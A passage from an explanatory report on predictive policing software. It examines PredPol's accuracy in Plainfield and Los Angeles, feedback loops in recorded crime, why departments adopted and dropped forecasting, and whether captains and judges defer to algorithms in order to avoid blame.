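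*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from Pittsburgh. The study tested patrols in hot spots that a model predicted each week and found 25.3 percent fewer serious violent crimes over 12 months. This supports sending officers to places with a high predicted risk, but it doesn't show that the model did better than an ordinary hot-spot map would have.

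### Plainfield's 23,631 predictions

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, bought PredPol's software and then hardly used it. Patrols therefore had little chance to prevent the crimes it predicted, which makes the city's records unusually useful for checking its accuracy. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, a 2023 investigation by the US news outlet The Markup, compared the predictions with the city's crime reports.

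Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions, or 80 a day. Each covered one box, one shift of about 11 hours and one type of crime. Police visited 129 of the boxes during the predicted shift. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions for unvisited boxes matched a reported crime of the right type, a hit rate below 0.5 percent.

For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 boxes were hits, or 0.6 percent. Some of those boxes overlapped, so the 32 hits covered only 20 of the 139 reported robberies and assaults. The burglary predictions were less accurate. Of 10,141 predictions, 0.1 percent were hits, and they covered 8 of 116 burglaries. The Markup had even drawn the boxes slightly larger than the software did, to allow for imprecise addresses.

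Captain David Guarino told the reporters that the department had wanted to reduce crime more effectively and had thought that predicting where officers should be would help. Guarino wasn't sure that it had. Explaining why the department dropped the software, the captain said, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Doubts about accuracy also contributed to the decision. The contract listed fees of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for another year, money that Guarino thought the department could have spent on its summer mentoring programme for children.

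Officials in Plainfield said that even the 129 visits were coincidences, since officers were driving around a small city anyway. PredPol's website, however, quoted a Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, who described a robbery ten feet from a prediction and said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino wasn't familiar with the robbery and didn't know how Brown had reached that conclusion. Brown retired in 2018, and the reporters couldn't reach him.

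### What a low hit rate means

The hit rate depends heavily on how much crime there is and how many boxes the software marks, so a rate below 0.5 percent is less damning than it sounds. Plainfield had 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in those ten months, or just over one a day, while the software marked 80 boxes a day. If each of those crimes had fallen inside exactly one box, the hit rate would have been only 336 ÷ 23,760, or 1.4 percent.

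The hit rate was also low in the software's most favourable trial. In Southwest Division, the software placed 40 boxes a day for 117 days and correctly predicted 46 crimes, a hit rate of about 1 percent across about 4,680 boxes. The boxes were about the same size as Plainfield's, and the shifts were slightly longer. The success in Los Angeles and the failure in Plainfield therefore look much more alike when compared by hit rate.

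A captain needs to know whether the marked places had more crime than other places. A rough calculation suggests that the software did a good deal better than chance for robbery and assault, although The Markup concluded that it did only "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 boxes of the size the reporters used. Its 139 robberies and assaults over 297 days come to about 0.47 a day, or 0.22 in an average shift. A box placed at random would have had a hit rate of 0.22 ÷ 465, or about 0.05 percent. The software's hit rate was 0.56 percent, around 12 times as high. For burglary, by the same calculation, its hit rate was only two to four times as high as chance, based on just eight burglaries.

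Doing better than random selection is still a low standard, because an officer who knows the city wouldn't choose places at random. A better test would compare the predictions with a hot-spot map of Plainfield that had the same number of boxes and was scored against the same crimes, but nobody has published one. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from training and experience. When the department raised their doubts with PredPol, the company replied that its software might not work very well in places with little crime.

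At Plainfield's hit rate, a patrol would have to cover about 180 robbery and assault boxes, each for a whole shift, to be present for one such crime. Wrong predictions can do damage as well as waste time. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early academic paper by two of the company's founders, told The Markup that police can harm the places they are sent to, so predicting crime where it doesn't occur is "destructive".

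### Why experience teaches a captain so little

A year of using the map may not show a captain whether it works, partly because patrols can prevent the crimes that would have proved the forecast right. If a burglar sees the car and goes home, the box counts as a miss. In Southwest Division, 4.7 percent of crimes fell inside the software's boxes when officers didn't have the map, and 3.9 percent did when they had it. That drop is small enough to be chance, but *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) offers independent evidence of the effect. Jabri used details of how one large urban police force ran its programme to isolate the police presence that the algorithm had caused, and found that it reduced serious property crime. A captain who sends patrols to every box may therefore see fewer hits than one who ignores the same map.

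Leaving the boxes unpatrolled would solve that problem, but hits are so rare that the captain would need thousands of boxes. Suppose one forecast has a true hit rate of 0.5 percent and another has 1 percent, so that the second is twice as good. The standard formula for the number of boxes needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99] ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The expression in square brackets is the random variation in hits and misses, and the last term is the square of the gap between the two rates. The result is 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or roughly 4,700 unpatrolled boxes for each forecast. That many boxes would produce about 24 hits for the worse forecast and 47 for the better one.

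The Southwest test was almost exactly this size, with about 4,680 boxes for each method, and 20 crimes in one set and 46 in the other. It took almost eight months in a busy division, and the trial was designed to leave some boxes unused each day. A captain would need even more boxes, because the formula assumes that each one adds new information, while the software marks many of the same places day after day.

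One officer's experience is far more limited. Suppose an officer keeps track of 400 boxes a year and patrols have no effect on crime. The worse forecast would produce two hits on average and the better one four, but the better one would produce two or fewer in about one year in four. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has argued that expert intuition develops only where patterns are stable and people get prompt feedback on their judgements. Officers get no feedback when a patrol deters a burglar, but they do occasionally see a striking coincidence, such as the robbery ten feet from a box in Plainfield. With 80 boxes a day, some crimes will happen near a box even if the forecast is poor.

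### The feedback loop

For some crimes, patrols instead increase the number recorded. Police usually learn of a burglary because the victim calls, but they mostly learn of drug dealing by seeing it. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), explains that software that learns from crimes officers find sends them back to places where they have already looked. They find more crime there, and the new records justify the next patrol. The group demonstrated this by running a real predictive policing algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California.

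Two invented streets, A and B, have the same amount of drug dealing and the same amount of burglary. By chance, Street A starts with 12 records of each crime and Street B with 10. Every week the captain sends eight patrols to the street with more records and two to the other. Each patrol records two drug offences. Victims on each street report five burglaries a week, wherever the patrols go.

| | Drug records, A and B | A's share | Burglary reports, A and B | A's share |
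|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 and 10 | 55% | 12 and 10 | 55% |
| After week 1 | 28 and 14 | 67% | 17 and 15 | 53% |
| After week 2 | 44 and 18 | 71% | 22 and 20 | 52% |
| After week 3 | 60 and 22 | 73% | 27 and 25 | 52% |

After three weeks, the drug records make street A look almost three times as bad as street B, although the two are identical. A's share of those records will keep rising towards 80 percent, the share of patrols it gets. The burglary reports approach the true, equal split because they don't depend on where the officers are. If patrols also deterred burglars, burglary reports from A would fall and the software would eventually send the patrols to B.

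In the developers' reply, Brantingham and colleagues point out that most place-based systems, including the one in the Los Angeles trial, use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, rather than arrests. They accept that a feedback loop could still form, but say it would lead police towards places where residents ask for help.

That answers much of the objection for burglary, though victim reports are also incomplete. Fewer than half of violent and property crimes in the United States in 2022 were reported to the police, according to federal figures cited by The Markup, and the proportion differs by race and income. Departments also choose which crimes to forecast. Plainfield included gun crime, which officers may discover on patrol, and its records didn't show whether an officer or a resident had made each report.

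Brantingham and colleagues also compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference between software days and analyst days in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested. Total arrests in the three divisions stayed about the same or fell slightly on software days, but officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes. The researchers attribute this to the software's boxes having more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar under both methods in two divisions. In Foothill, the rate was 8.5 percent in the software's boxes and 14.9 percent in the analysts' boxes.

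The trial compared the software with human analysts, so it can't show whether either sent police to the right neighbourhoods or whether the arrests were fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. They also limit their conclusion to forecasts built on reported burglaries and car crime, and say pessimism may be warranted for systems that use data on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. The doubling of arrests inside the boxes shows why, since a system trained on those arrests would have been more likely to send officers back.

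A captain who judges a forecast by its hits can underrate or overrate it, because patrols that deter burglars make a burglary forecast look less accurate than it is, and patrols that find drugs make a drug forecast look more accurate.

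## Why do police departments adopt crime forecasting, and why do many drop it?

A police chief, a city council or a donor usually chooses the forecasting software that captains use. In Los Angeles, the process began when police chief William Bratton sent a lieutenant to the University of California, Los Angeles, to look for research that might help fight crime. The lieutenant found Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who had modelled how people first settled the Tibetan plateau and who later co-founded PredPol, according to The Markup's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021).

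The Los Angeles police helped develop the method, so they had nobody to copy. Over the next few years, other chiefs bought a finished product with very little independent evidence that it worked. Even the Shreveport trial wasn't published until 2014. Two ideas from the sociology of organisations may help explain why so many chiefs bought the software anyway.

### Funders, peers and the profession

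DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, identify three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, and includes the demands of governments and funders. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when they are unsure what works. Normative pressure comes from a profession's shared training and standards.

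Police departments faced all three pressures, though "coercive" is a strong word for what funders did. The Markup found that the US Department of Justice encouraged departments to try forecasting and gave grants to at least 11 cities from 2009 onwards. The LAPD received $3 million for various projects. These grants made forecasting cheaper to adopt but didn't require it. When members of Congress asked in 2020 which police forces had used grants for forecasting, the Justice Department had kept no "specific records", according to Gizmodo.

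Budget cuts had a similar effect. After the 2008 downturn, many forces were losing officers, and some chiefs hoped technology would make up for the losses. The Police Executive Research Forum's *How Are Innovations in Technology Transforming Policing?* (2012) describes Camden, New Jersey, which had lost nearly half its force. Its police identified hot spots through CompStat and used GPS to check that patrol cars drove through them often enough. Camden was using ordinary hot spots, but a chief facing similar losses could easily see the appeal of software meant to direct the remaining patrols better. Tight budgets also led departments to cut technology spending, which could discourage adoption.

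The forum's report came out of a meeting of more than 100 police chiefs and other leaders in Washington in April 2011. Chiefs at such meetings learn what their colleagues consider modern policing. The charitable foundation of Motorola Solutions, which sells communications equipment to police, paid for the report's publication. The introduction predicted a new "Age of Technology" in policing over the next 10 to 20 years.

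PredPol also encouraged chiefs to look at what other departments were doing. Its slides listed "current and near term deployments" in 12 places as of 2013, including Seattle and San Francisco, according to Vice's *Dozens of cities have secretly experimented with predictive policing software*. That phrase covers both departments that had the software and departments the company expected to have it soon. San Francisco and Columbia, South Carolina, both on the list, later told reporters they had no relevant documents. They may still have used the software, since the LAPD gave the same answer after years as a customer.

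### Adopting a practice without using it

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that an organisation can gain from adopting a respected technique even if it does nothing for the organisation's work, because it makes the organisation look modern and responsible, which helps to protect its funding and public support. If the technique gets in the way of the job, managers can change the official plan and let the daily work carry on as before. They then have a reason not to inspect too closely, and they take it on good faith that people are following the plan.

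This would explain how a department like Plainfield could pay for forecasts and hardly use them. By 2021, The Markup had found two more departments that were paying PredPol but told reporters they had stopped using it. A captain in such a department can ignore the forecasts for months without anyone objecting.

Departments can also leave forecasts unused for practical reasons. In Shreveport, commanders meant to use them but ran short of officers and cars. To tell whether a department had practical problems or mainly wanted to look modern, we would need to know what the chief wanted when the department bought the system. A chief who wanted results would probably have measured crime before and after, while one who mainly wanted to look modern would have had less reason to do so.

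### What the surveys counted

Surveys of adoption give very different figures, mostly because their questions differed. The Police Executive Research Forum surveyed police agencies in March 2011 and defined predictive policing as "the advanced use of information/technology to predict and prevent crime". *Policing Predictive Policing* (Ferguson, 2017) cites a 2012 survey about departments' plans. *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools*, from CLOSUP, a policy centre at the University of Michigan, reports how likely local governments in the state thought their police were to use such tools, as of spring 2024. The table also includes Robinson and Koepke's count of large forces.

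| Date | Who | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | More than 70 US police agencies | Already used "some form" of predictive policing | 70% |
| March 2011 | The same agencies | Planned to increase use within five years | 90% |
| 2012 | Almost 200 US police agencies | Planned to start or increase use within two to five years | 70% |
| 2016 | The 50 largest US forces | Had used a forecasting system, by the researchers' count | At least 40% |
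| Spring 2024 | Michigan local governments | Police already used predictive tools | 2% |
| Spring 2024 | The same governments | Police were likely to adopt them | 17% |

The 2011 definition was broad enough to include marking past crimes on a map with pins. When the forum asked for details, 24 agencies mentioned crime-mapping software and 15 mentioned using past data to allocate resources. The forum also refers to 69 agencies that used predictive policing. If they made up 70 percent of respondents, that would mean about 99 agencies responded, well above the "more than 70" that the forum reports. The survey is better evidence that police chiefs wanted to use predictive policing than that they were using it.

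The Michigan figures cover many villages and townships that would never have bought such software, and the people answering were not police, so the figures don't show that use collapsed between 2011 and 2024. Among places with more than 30,000 residents, 7 percent reported that police already used such tools and 26 percent thought adoption likely. Across the state, 51 percent of local governments didn't know whether police would adopt them.

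### Police Scotland: the same pressures, little appetite

Kearney, Hron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Use-Cases*, interviewed 40 Police Scotland employees between July and September 2023 about the future of data science in the force: 15 operational officers, nine desk-based or embedded officers, 11 civilians and five leaders. The force was under much the same financial pressure as the American departments. It had formed in 2013 from eight regional forces, partly to save money, and had 900 fewer officers ten years later.

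Hardly anyone wanted predictive mapping. The few who wanted predictive tools wanted them for resource allocation and route planning. Most operational officers asked for simpler things, such as one database they could search instead of several. Leaders felt more pressure to innovate but were as sceptical of prediction as their officers.

Much of this scepticism came from experience. Interviewees remembered IT projects that had arrived half finished and an earlier leadership that had set targets for searches and speeding tickets. They suspected that the enthusiasm for data was mostly hype or a way of cutting costs. The leaders also worried about public opinion. One explained why Scotland had avoided facial recognition: "If it impacts public confidence, we won't do it." Meyer and Rowan's argument therefore applies to rejecting a technique as well as adopting one, since a force that wants to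 look legitimate will adopt what the public admires and avoid what it dislikes.

One officer recalled that the force had used a "mysterious calculator" that took in figures and gave the exact number of officers each subdivision should have. The officer thought the results made no sense on the ground, and neither the officer nor the officer's divisional commander knew how it worked. The officer suspected that commanders were deliberately kept from understanding the calculation because they "would be fighting it" if they did. This is one person's recollection, and the calculator set staffing levels rather than forecasting crime, but it shows how a commander can be given a computed number with no means of challenging it.

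The interviews can't represent all of Police Scotland or other police forces. The force's data strategy team helped recruit the participants, and data staff were over-represented. This makes the lack of interest in forecasting more striking, since one might expect people who work with data to like it. The force also reviewed the paper before publication and asked for minor changes, but Kearney and colleagues report that these did not affect the findings.

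### Atlanta's 90 days

Chiefs who adopted forecasting could point to successes such as Atlanta's. The department had been planning its daily patrols with hot-spot maps and some street-level intelligence. In July 2013 it added PredPol's forecasts of burglary, car theft and robbery in two of its six zones for 90 days. Turner, Brantingham and Mohler's *Atlanta police chief highlights innovative use of PredPol’s predictive policing* reports that, compared with the previous 90 days, crime fell by 8 percent in one zone and 9 percent in the other, while it rose by 1 to 8 percent in the zones without the software. The department expanded the forecasts to the whole city that November.

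George Turner was Atlanta's police chief, and his two co-authors had founded PredPol. Their article ran in Police Chief Magazine's *Technology Talk* column, where other chiefs would see it. They wrote that the department had also reviewed the science and liked how easily the software fitted into its daily operations. But Turner had told a television station on 19 September, before the 90 days were up, that PredPol "puts us on the cutting edge".

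Accounts differ on how much crime fell in Atlanta. PredPol's own account, in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* (2014), gives falls of 7 and 9 percent, neither of which matches the headline. Route Fifty (2015) compared the pilot with the previous year, which makes the software look better because crime in Atlanta was already falling. It had dropped by 33 percent since 2002, or roughly 3.6 percent a year, according to Decaturish's *Smart fighting* (2014). Police officials also credited a record force of 2,000 officers with part of the 2013 decline, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

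The comparison with the other four zones is better, because a citywide trend or a change of season should have affected all six. But its reliability depends on how the department chose its two zones. Departments often try a new tool where crime has recently been bad. A zone with an unusually bad spring will probably have a more normal summer whatever the police do, a tendency called regression to the mean.

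Suppose six zones each average 400 crimes every 90 days, and nothing about them changes. In spring their counts vary by chance, and the chief picks the two zones with the highest counts for the pilot. In summer, to keep the example simple, every zone has exactly 400 crimes.

| Invented zone | Spring | Summer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pilot) | 438 | 400 | −9% |
| B (pilot) | 435 | 400 | −8% |
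| C | 396 | 400 | +1% |
| D | 388 | 400 | +3% |
| E | 381 | 400 | +5% |
| F | 370 | 400 | +8% |

Software that had no effect would have produced Atlanta's results. If crimes happened independently of each other, a count that averages 400 would typically differ from that average by about √400 = 20, or 5 percent. The spring counts in the table typically differ by about 7 percent, which is a plausible amount of scatter because near repeats make crimes come in runs.

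If Atlanta chose its zones for some other reason, regression to the mean would be a weaker explanation, but luck would still be a good one. There are 15 ways to pick two zones out of six, so if the department had chosen the zones at random and the software had no effect, the pilot zones would still have had a one in 15 chance, or 6.7 percent, of doing better than all the others. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent, so a comparison of how the six zones ranked could never have met the usual standard. Several years of earlier counts for each zone would have shown whether swings of 8 or 9 percent were normal.

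The forecasts may have helped in Atlanta, but the pilot gave chiefs in other cities very little reason to think so. Some departments didn't wait for the results. Norcross, a small city nearby, began using PredPol in August 2013, while Atlanta's pilot was still running, according to Route Fifty. The city later reported a 20 percent fall in the crimes that the software covered. Successes also get more publicity than failures. If 20 departments try worthless software and crime is equally likely to rise or fall in each, about ten will see a fall, and the vendor will publicize those ten.

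Atlanta stopped using PredPol in 2016. The police department had never had a contract because the Atlanta Police Foundation, a separate organisation, supplied the software. Haskins (2018) filed a public records request, *Predpol documents, Atlanta*, that asked for any validation studies. The department found two policies that mentioned the program and had nothing else to provide. Three years later, it answered another request, *Predictive policing software* (Lipton, 2021), by saying that PredPol had been "part of a pilot program". The department had cited the program's results when it announced a citywide expansion, but it apparently kept no evaluation of what followed, as one would expect from Meyer and Rowan.

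### Why departments stopped

The Markup identified 38 US agencies that had received at least six months of PredPol's forecasts between 2018 and 2021. By late 2021, 23 of them were no longer customers. Two others were paying for the software but not using it, so 25 of the 38, or about two-thirds, had stopped using it. PredPol said that 38 was not an accurate count of its clients. The count also leaves out departments that quit before 2018, such as Atlanta's.

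Cost is the most comfortable reason for departments to give when they drop crime forecasting. The LAPD blamed budget constraints when it dropped PredPol in 2020, but it was already getting the software free by 2019, so the fee can't easily explain the decision. The fee can't explain Atlanta's decision either, since the foundation had provided the software. Free software still takes up staff time, though. In Milpitas, California, Lieutenant Greg Mack evaluated PredPol a year after the department signed up and called it "time consuming and impractical".

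Public opposition mattered in some cities. Before the LAPD's decision, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, had protested at a police commission meeting, and the inspector general could not determine whether the software worked. The city council of Santa Cruz, one of PredPol's first customers, banned predictive policing in June 2020. In other places there was little opposition because few people knew about the forecasts. The Markup spoke to advocates in at least six cities who did not know that their police used PredPol. Among the 38 agencies, only Elgin voiced concern that the software marked poorer and less white neighbourhoods far more often than others, a pattern its deputy chief called "bias-by-proxy".

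Doubts about the software's benefit are more common. Mack found no evidence that it had significantly lowered crime in Milpitas. In Tracy, California, the police department's chief of staff wrote that PredPol "was not the program that we thought it was". Police in Piscataway, New Jersey, and West Springfield, Massachusetts, either found it unhelpful or couldn't judge whether it worked. One reason may be that the software largely sent officers to areas they already knew. The Markup analyzed more than 270,000 arrests in 11 cities and found that the places with the most predictions tended to have high arrest rates before the software flagged them.

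PredPol did well in the Kent trial, but The Canary reported that Kent Police dropped predictive policing in 2018. It also found that Warwickshire and Cheshire had given it up. Kearney and colleagues note that many British projects ended soon after their first tests, usually without a formal reason.

These departments most likely dropped forecasting because few people in them depended on it, which made it easy to cancel. A chief who had to save money or answer protesters could give up a map that captains rarely opened and that nobody had shown to reduce crime. This is partly a guess, since only 13 of the 38 agencies answered The Markup's questions, and most of those said only that they no longer used the software. Some departments may also have tried the software and stopped when it didn't help, as Milpitas seems to have done.

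### What is in use in 2026

PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a US company best known for its gunshot sensors, bought parts of the business but told The Markup that it had bought none of the crime prediction technology or source code. It didn't need them because it already owned a competitor, HunchLab, the software in the Chicago and Philadelphia studies. SoundThinking had acquired HunchLab under its earlier name, ShotSpotter, as The Markup's *Does predictive police technology contribute to bias* (2020) mentions, and later sold a version of the software as ResourceRouter.

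Nobody has a reliable count of the departments that still use forecasts. The Justice Department didn't keep one, and public lists can be out of date. In 2026 the Atlas of Surveillance's *Atlanta Police Department* entry still listed the city under predictive policing with Geolitica as the vendor, ten years after Atlanta stopped and more than two years after the company closed.

Governments are still interested in crime forecasting. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an interactive crime map of England and Wales that would use AI to forecast where offences such as knife crime are likely. It asked for prototypes by April 2026 and wants the map running by 2030. If it succeeds, British commanders will receive forecasts from central government, over which they will have less control than over software bought by a local chief.

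In the United States, forecasting has become harder to recognise. When The Markup contacted Microsoft, Accenture and ShotSpotter in 2021, all three distanced themselves from "predictive policing", although each had earlier pitched or publicised products for it. Shakeer Rahman of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told the National Academies workshop that the term was going out of favour while similar methods remained part of everyday policing. Rahman also described a move towards central platforms that could combine predictions with body cameras and gunshot detection. A department that buys such a platform may get forecasts without deciding to adopt them, and its captains may see them on the same screen as other police information.

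## Why is a computer forecast easier to defend than a captain's own judgement?

A captain who sends patrols to the wrong place may have to explain the decision to a police chief, a city councillor or a newspaper. Any of them can check whether the software marked that block, but they can't check a captain's hunch about it. A captain might therefore follow a forecast without trusting it much, simply because the decision will be easier to defend later.

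Captains may defer to a forecast because it is easier to defend than their own judgement, but only if someone holds them answerable for crime and blames them less when they follow the software. There is good evidence that some departments question their captains closely. There is much less evidence that following a forecast protects them, and most of it is about judges.

### A CompStat meeting

In 1994, under Commissioner William Bratton, the New York City Police Department began holding CompStat meetings, where senior police question district commanders. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says the meetings were meant to improve accountability inside the department and encourage local problem-solving. It says there is limited evidence of their effect on crime.

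WFAE (2016), a US public radio station, described a New York meeting of about a hundred police leaders. The chief of department, James O'Neill, asked for an overview of the Bronx. The borough's commander, Larry Nikunen, stepped up to a podium, admitted to "a couple of rough weeks" and said crime had stabilised. The group then spent hours going through the Bronx block by block.

In San Francisco, a reporter for the news site Mission Local watched captains answer questions for up to 45 minutes each. When Captain Stephen Tacchini explained why drugs, prostitution and street violence were a problem in parts of the Mission District, the commander in charge of CompStat asked "what we're going to do to get rid of it".

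Willis, Mastrofski and Weisburd (2007), in *Making Sense of COMPSTAT*, studied COMPSTAT meetings in Lowell, Massachusetts; Minneapolis; and Newark, New Jersey. District commanders spent hours poring over reports and maps before each meeting. There, they showed their competence by knowing where and when crimes had happened and what the suspects looked like, and spent little time explaining how they had chosen a response. Their superiors judged them mainly on whether they had an answer, and much less on its quality.

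A commander could in theory lose their job over a poor answer, but nobody Willis and colleagues interviewed could recall that happening. The meetings were rarely confrontational, though officers of all ranks thought of them as punitive. Commanders mostly feared looking bad in front of their peers.

New York seems to have been harsher. *Measuring Metrics*, a commentary by a former NYPD commander, says that CompStat "clearly made and destroyed careers". The Village Voice's *NYPD Commanders Critique Comp Stat And The Reviews Aren’t Good* quotes anonymous senior officers who describe public embarrassment and meetings that could end careers. These are selected complaints, but *NYPD's Compstat* (Eterno and Silverman, 2010) also found that managers felt significantly more pressure in the CompStat era, especially to reduce serious crime. That pressure helped explain why some crime reports were falsified.

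Chicago, by contrast, had held CompStat meetings only sporadically for decades, and top leaders did not always attend, according to Kapustin and colleagues. Weak questioning at these meetings might help explain why the forecasts barely affected where the city's patrol cars went in 2017, even after a management reform. But Chicago differs from New York in many other ways, and nobody has compared how closely captains follow forecasts in departments with strict meetings and in those with lax ones.

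A forecast could be very useful to a captain at the podium, because "we put cars in the marked boxes" may be enough for a chief who wants an answer and rarely asks how the captain arrived at it. This is an inference, because Willis and colleagues did their fieldwork before forecasting software became common. An ordinary crime map might work just as well. In testimony transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *CompStat evolution and zone-based policing approach* (2025), New York's police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, described sending about 650 extra officers a day to small zones where crime had risen. Tisch called this a "data driven model", and it relied on recorded increases in crime, so a commander can give a defensible number without a forecast.

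### Porter's "Trust in Numbers"

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often adopt strict quantitative rules because they lack outsiders' trust, not because the rules give better answers. An official with secure standing can ask people to accept an expert judgement, but one whom outsiders suspect of favouritism or self-interest needs a method that anyone could apply with the same result, so that the decision seems to come from the method rather than the official.

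One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. When railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps responded with increasingly standardised calculations of costs and benefits. French state engineers also made such calculations, but they belonged to a secure elite and kept more freedom to use their own judgement.

"Objective" in this argument means impersonal rather than accurate. *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (Hartmann and Wenzelburger, 2021) quotes Porter's remark that scientific objectivity answers "a moral demand for impartiality and fairness". A rule can meet that demand even if an experienced official would have made a better decision.

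*Predict and Surveil*, Brayne's book on the Los Angeles police, links the department's turn to data partly to demands for accountability after cases such as the police beating of Rodney King, according to a review by La Fors. Police had to show outsiders that they were not acting on prejudice. A computer forecast could help them do so because, as Brayne and Christin found, people present predictive algorithms as objective.

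Porter's explanation fits individual captains less well. Captains in Lowell, Minneapolis and Newark faced suspicion from their superiors, and one in Lowell described CompStat as a way of "keeping them honest". But they used figures to describe crime and remained free to decide how to respond. Willis and colleagues found that captains rarely had to justify their strategies, and one felt "like the captain of my own ship". Porter's engineers, by contrast, had to produce a calculation that justified the project itself. Captains whose superiors leave deployment to them have less need for the protection a calculation offers.

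People outside the police don't always want impersonal rules to decide where officers go. In Lowell, a city councillor worried about drug crime in one neighbourhood asked for "more cops walking" there, and the newspaper's editor and local business owners wanted officers to be visible downtown. The extra foot patrols left fewer cars for areas with more crime. When one commander suggested using the crime figures more scientifically to allocate officers, colleagues showed little interest. A forecast would not have helped commanders much in defending a decision to send officers elsewhere to the councillor.

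### A blame calculation

Suppose a captain can follow either the forecast or personal judgement when sending out a patrol. The forecast is slightly worse, so the captain is more likely to miss a serious crime by following it. But superiors blame the captain twice as much (an invented figure) for a miss that results from personal judgement. The captain's expected blame is the chance of a miss multiplied by the blame for it.

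| Captain's choice | Chance of missing a serious crime | Blame after a miss | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Follow personal judgement | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |

A captain who wants only to avoid blame will follow the forecast. Over 1,000 such decisions, the captain would miss 100 serious crimes instead of 80 but receive 500 units of blame instead of 800.

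A miss is 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8 times as likely with personal judgement as with the forecast. Following the forecast is therefore safer for the captain only if a miss brings less than 0.8 times as much blame as it would after a personal decision. In this example, personal judgement becomes safer if the blame for a miss after following the forecast rises above 8.

Most captains presumably also care about the crime itself. If a missed crime matters to the captain by an amount c, whoever gets the blame, the two choices are equally attractive when:

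0.10 × (5 + c) = 0.08 × (10 + c)

This gives c = 15, so the captain would have to care about the crime one and a half times as much as about the harshest blame before choosing the better guide. If the forecast were more accurate than the captain, though, wanting to avoid blame would push the captain towards the right choice.

The calculation also holds only if people notice a miss and trace it to the captain's decision. They may do so after a shooting on a corner that residents had warned about. They are much less likely to do so after a burglary, since even in PredPol's favourable Los Angeles trial about 95 percent of the target crimes fell outside the boxes. A chief is more likely to ask about a month of rising burglaries than about one burglary outside the boxes.

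### What judges do

The best evidence that officials respond to this kind of incentive comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a June 2011 policy change. Judges could already see a computer-generated prediction of whether a defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date. The new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk.

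The calculation of risk stayed the same, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if judges cared only about the information in the prediction. But judges should have become more lenient if the recommendation gave them someone else to share the blame with when a released defendant committed a crime.

Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that increase may have come from judges who started considering the predictions only when the policy told them to. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

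The result fits the blame explanation, but Albright didn't measure blame. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they saw it as official policy. The study is still relevant to police because a forecast map resembles a recommendation more than a prediction. PredPol's map showed captains which boxes to patrol but not the probabilities.

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts. One admitted to sometimes using a risk score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". Judges cited the scores when doing so was politically useful and otherwise set them aside. A captain could similarly use a forecast to defend a deployment he or she had already chosen. In a CompStat meeting, this would look like deference even though the forecast had not affected the decision.

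The judges worried about releasing someone who then hurt people, but saw no similar public reaction when they detained someone unnecessarily. Captains may face a similar imbalance, since a patrol car on a quiet street is unlikely to make the news. Captains would then find it hard to leave a marked box unpatrolled, even when they doubt the forecast.

Hartmann and Wenzelburger expected to find that courts in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, used risk scores to avoid blame, but no one in their six interviews mentioned this. The interviewees said the scores reduced uncertainty and helped them make better decisions. The researchers had not asked about blame directly, and they acknowledge that people may not have wanted to admit to avoiding it. But officials who have to make hard decisions may simply be glad of more information, and the same could be true of captains.

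Judges are an imperfect stand-in for police. If someone a judge released commits a crime, everyone can see who made the decision. A captain who sends a car to one street instead of another is much harder to connect to a particular victim.

### Does the public blame officials less?

Researchers in the United States tested the assumption about blame by asking people to read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

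The first experiment combined two samples totalling 2,765 people. They blamed a judge more for following the algorithm's advice (by about 9 percent of the scale) or rejecting it (by about 6 percent) than for deciding alone. The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not statistically significant. People also blamed the algorithm, but that didn't reduce the blame they gave the judge. A repeat with 1,423 people found no significant differences in blame between the three situations.

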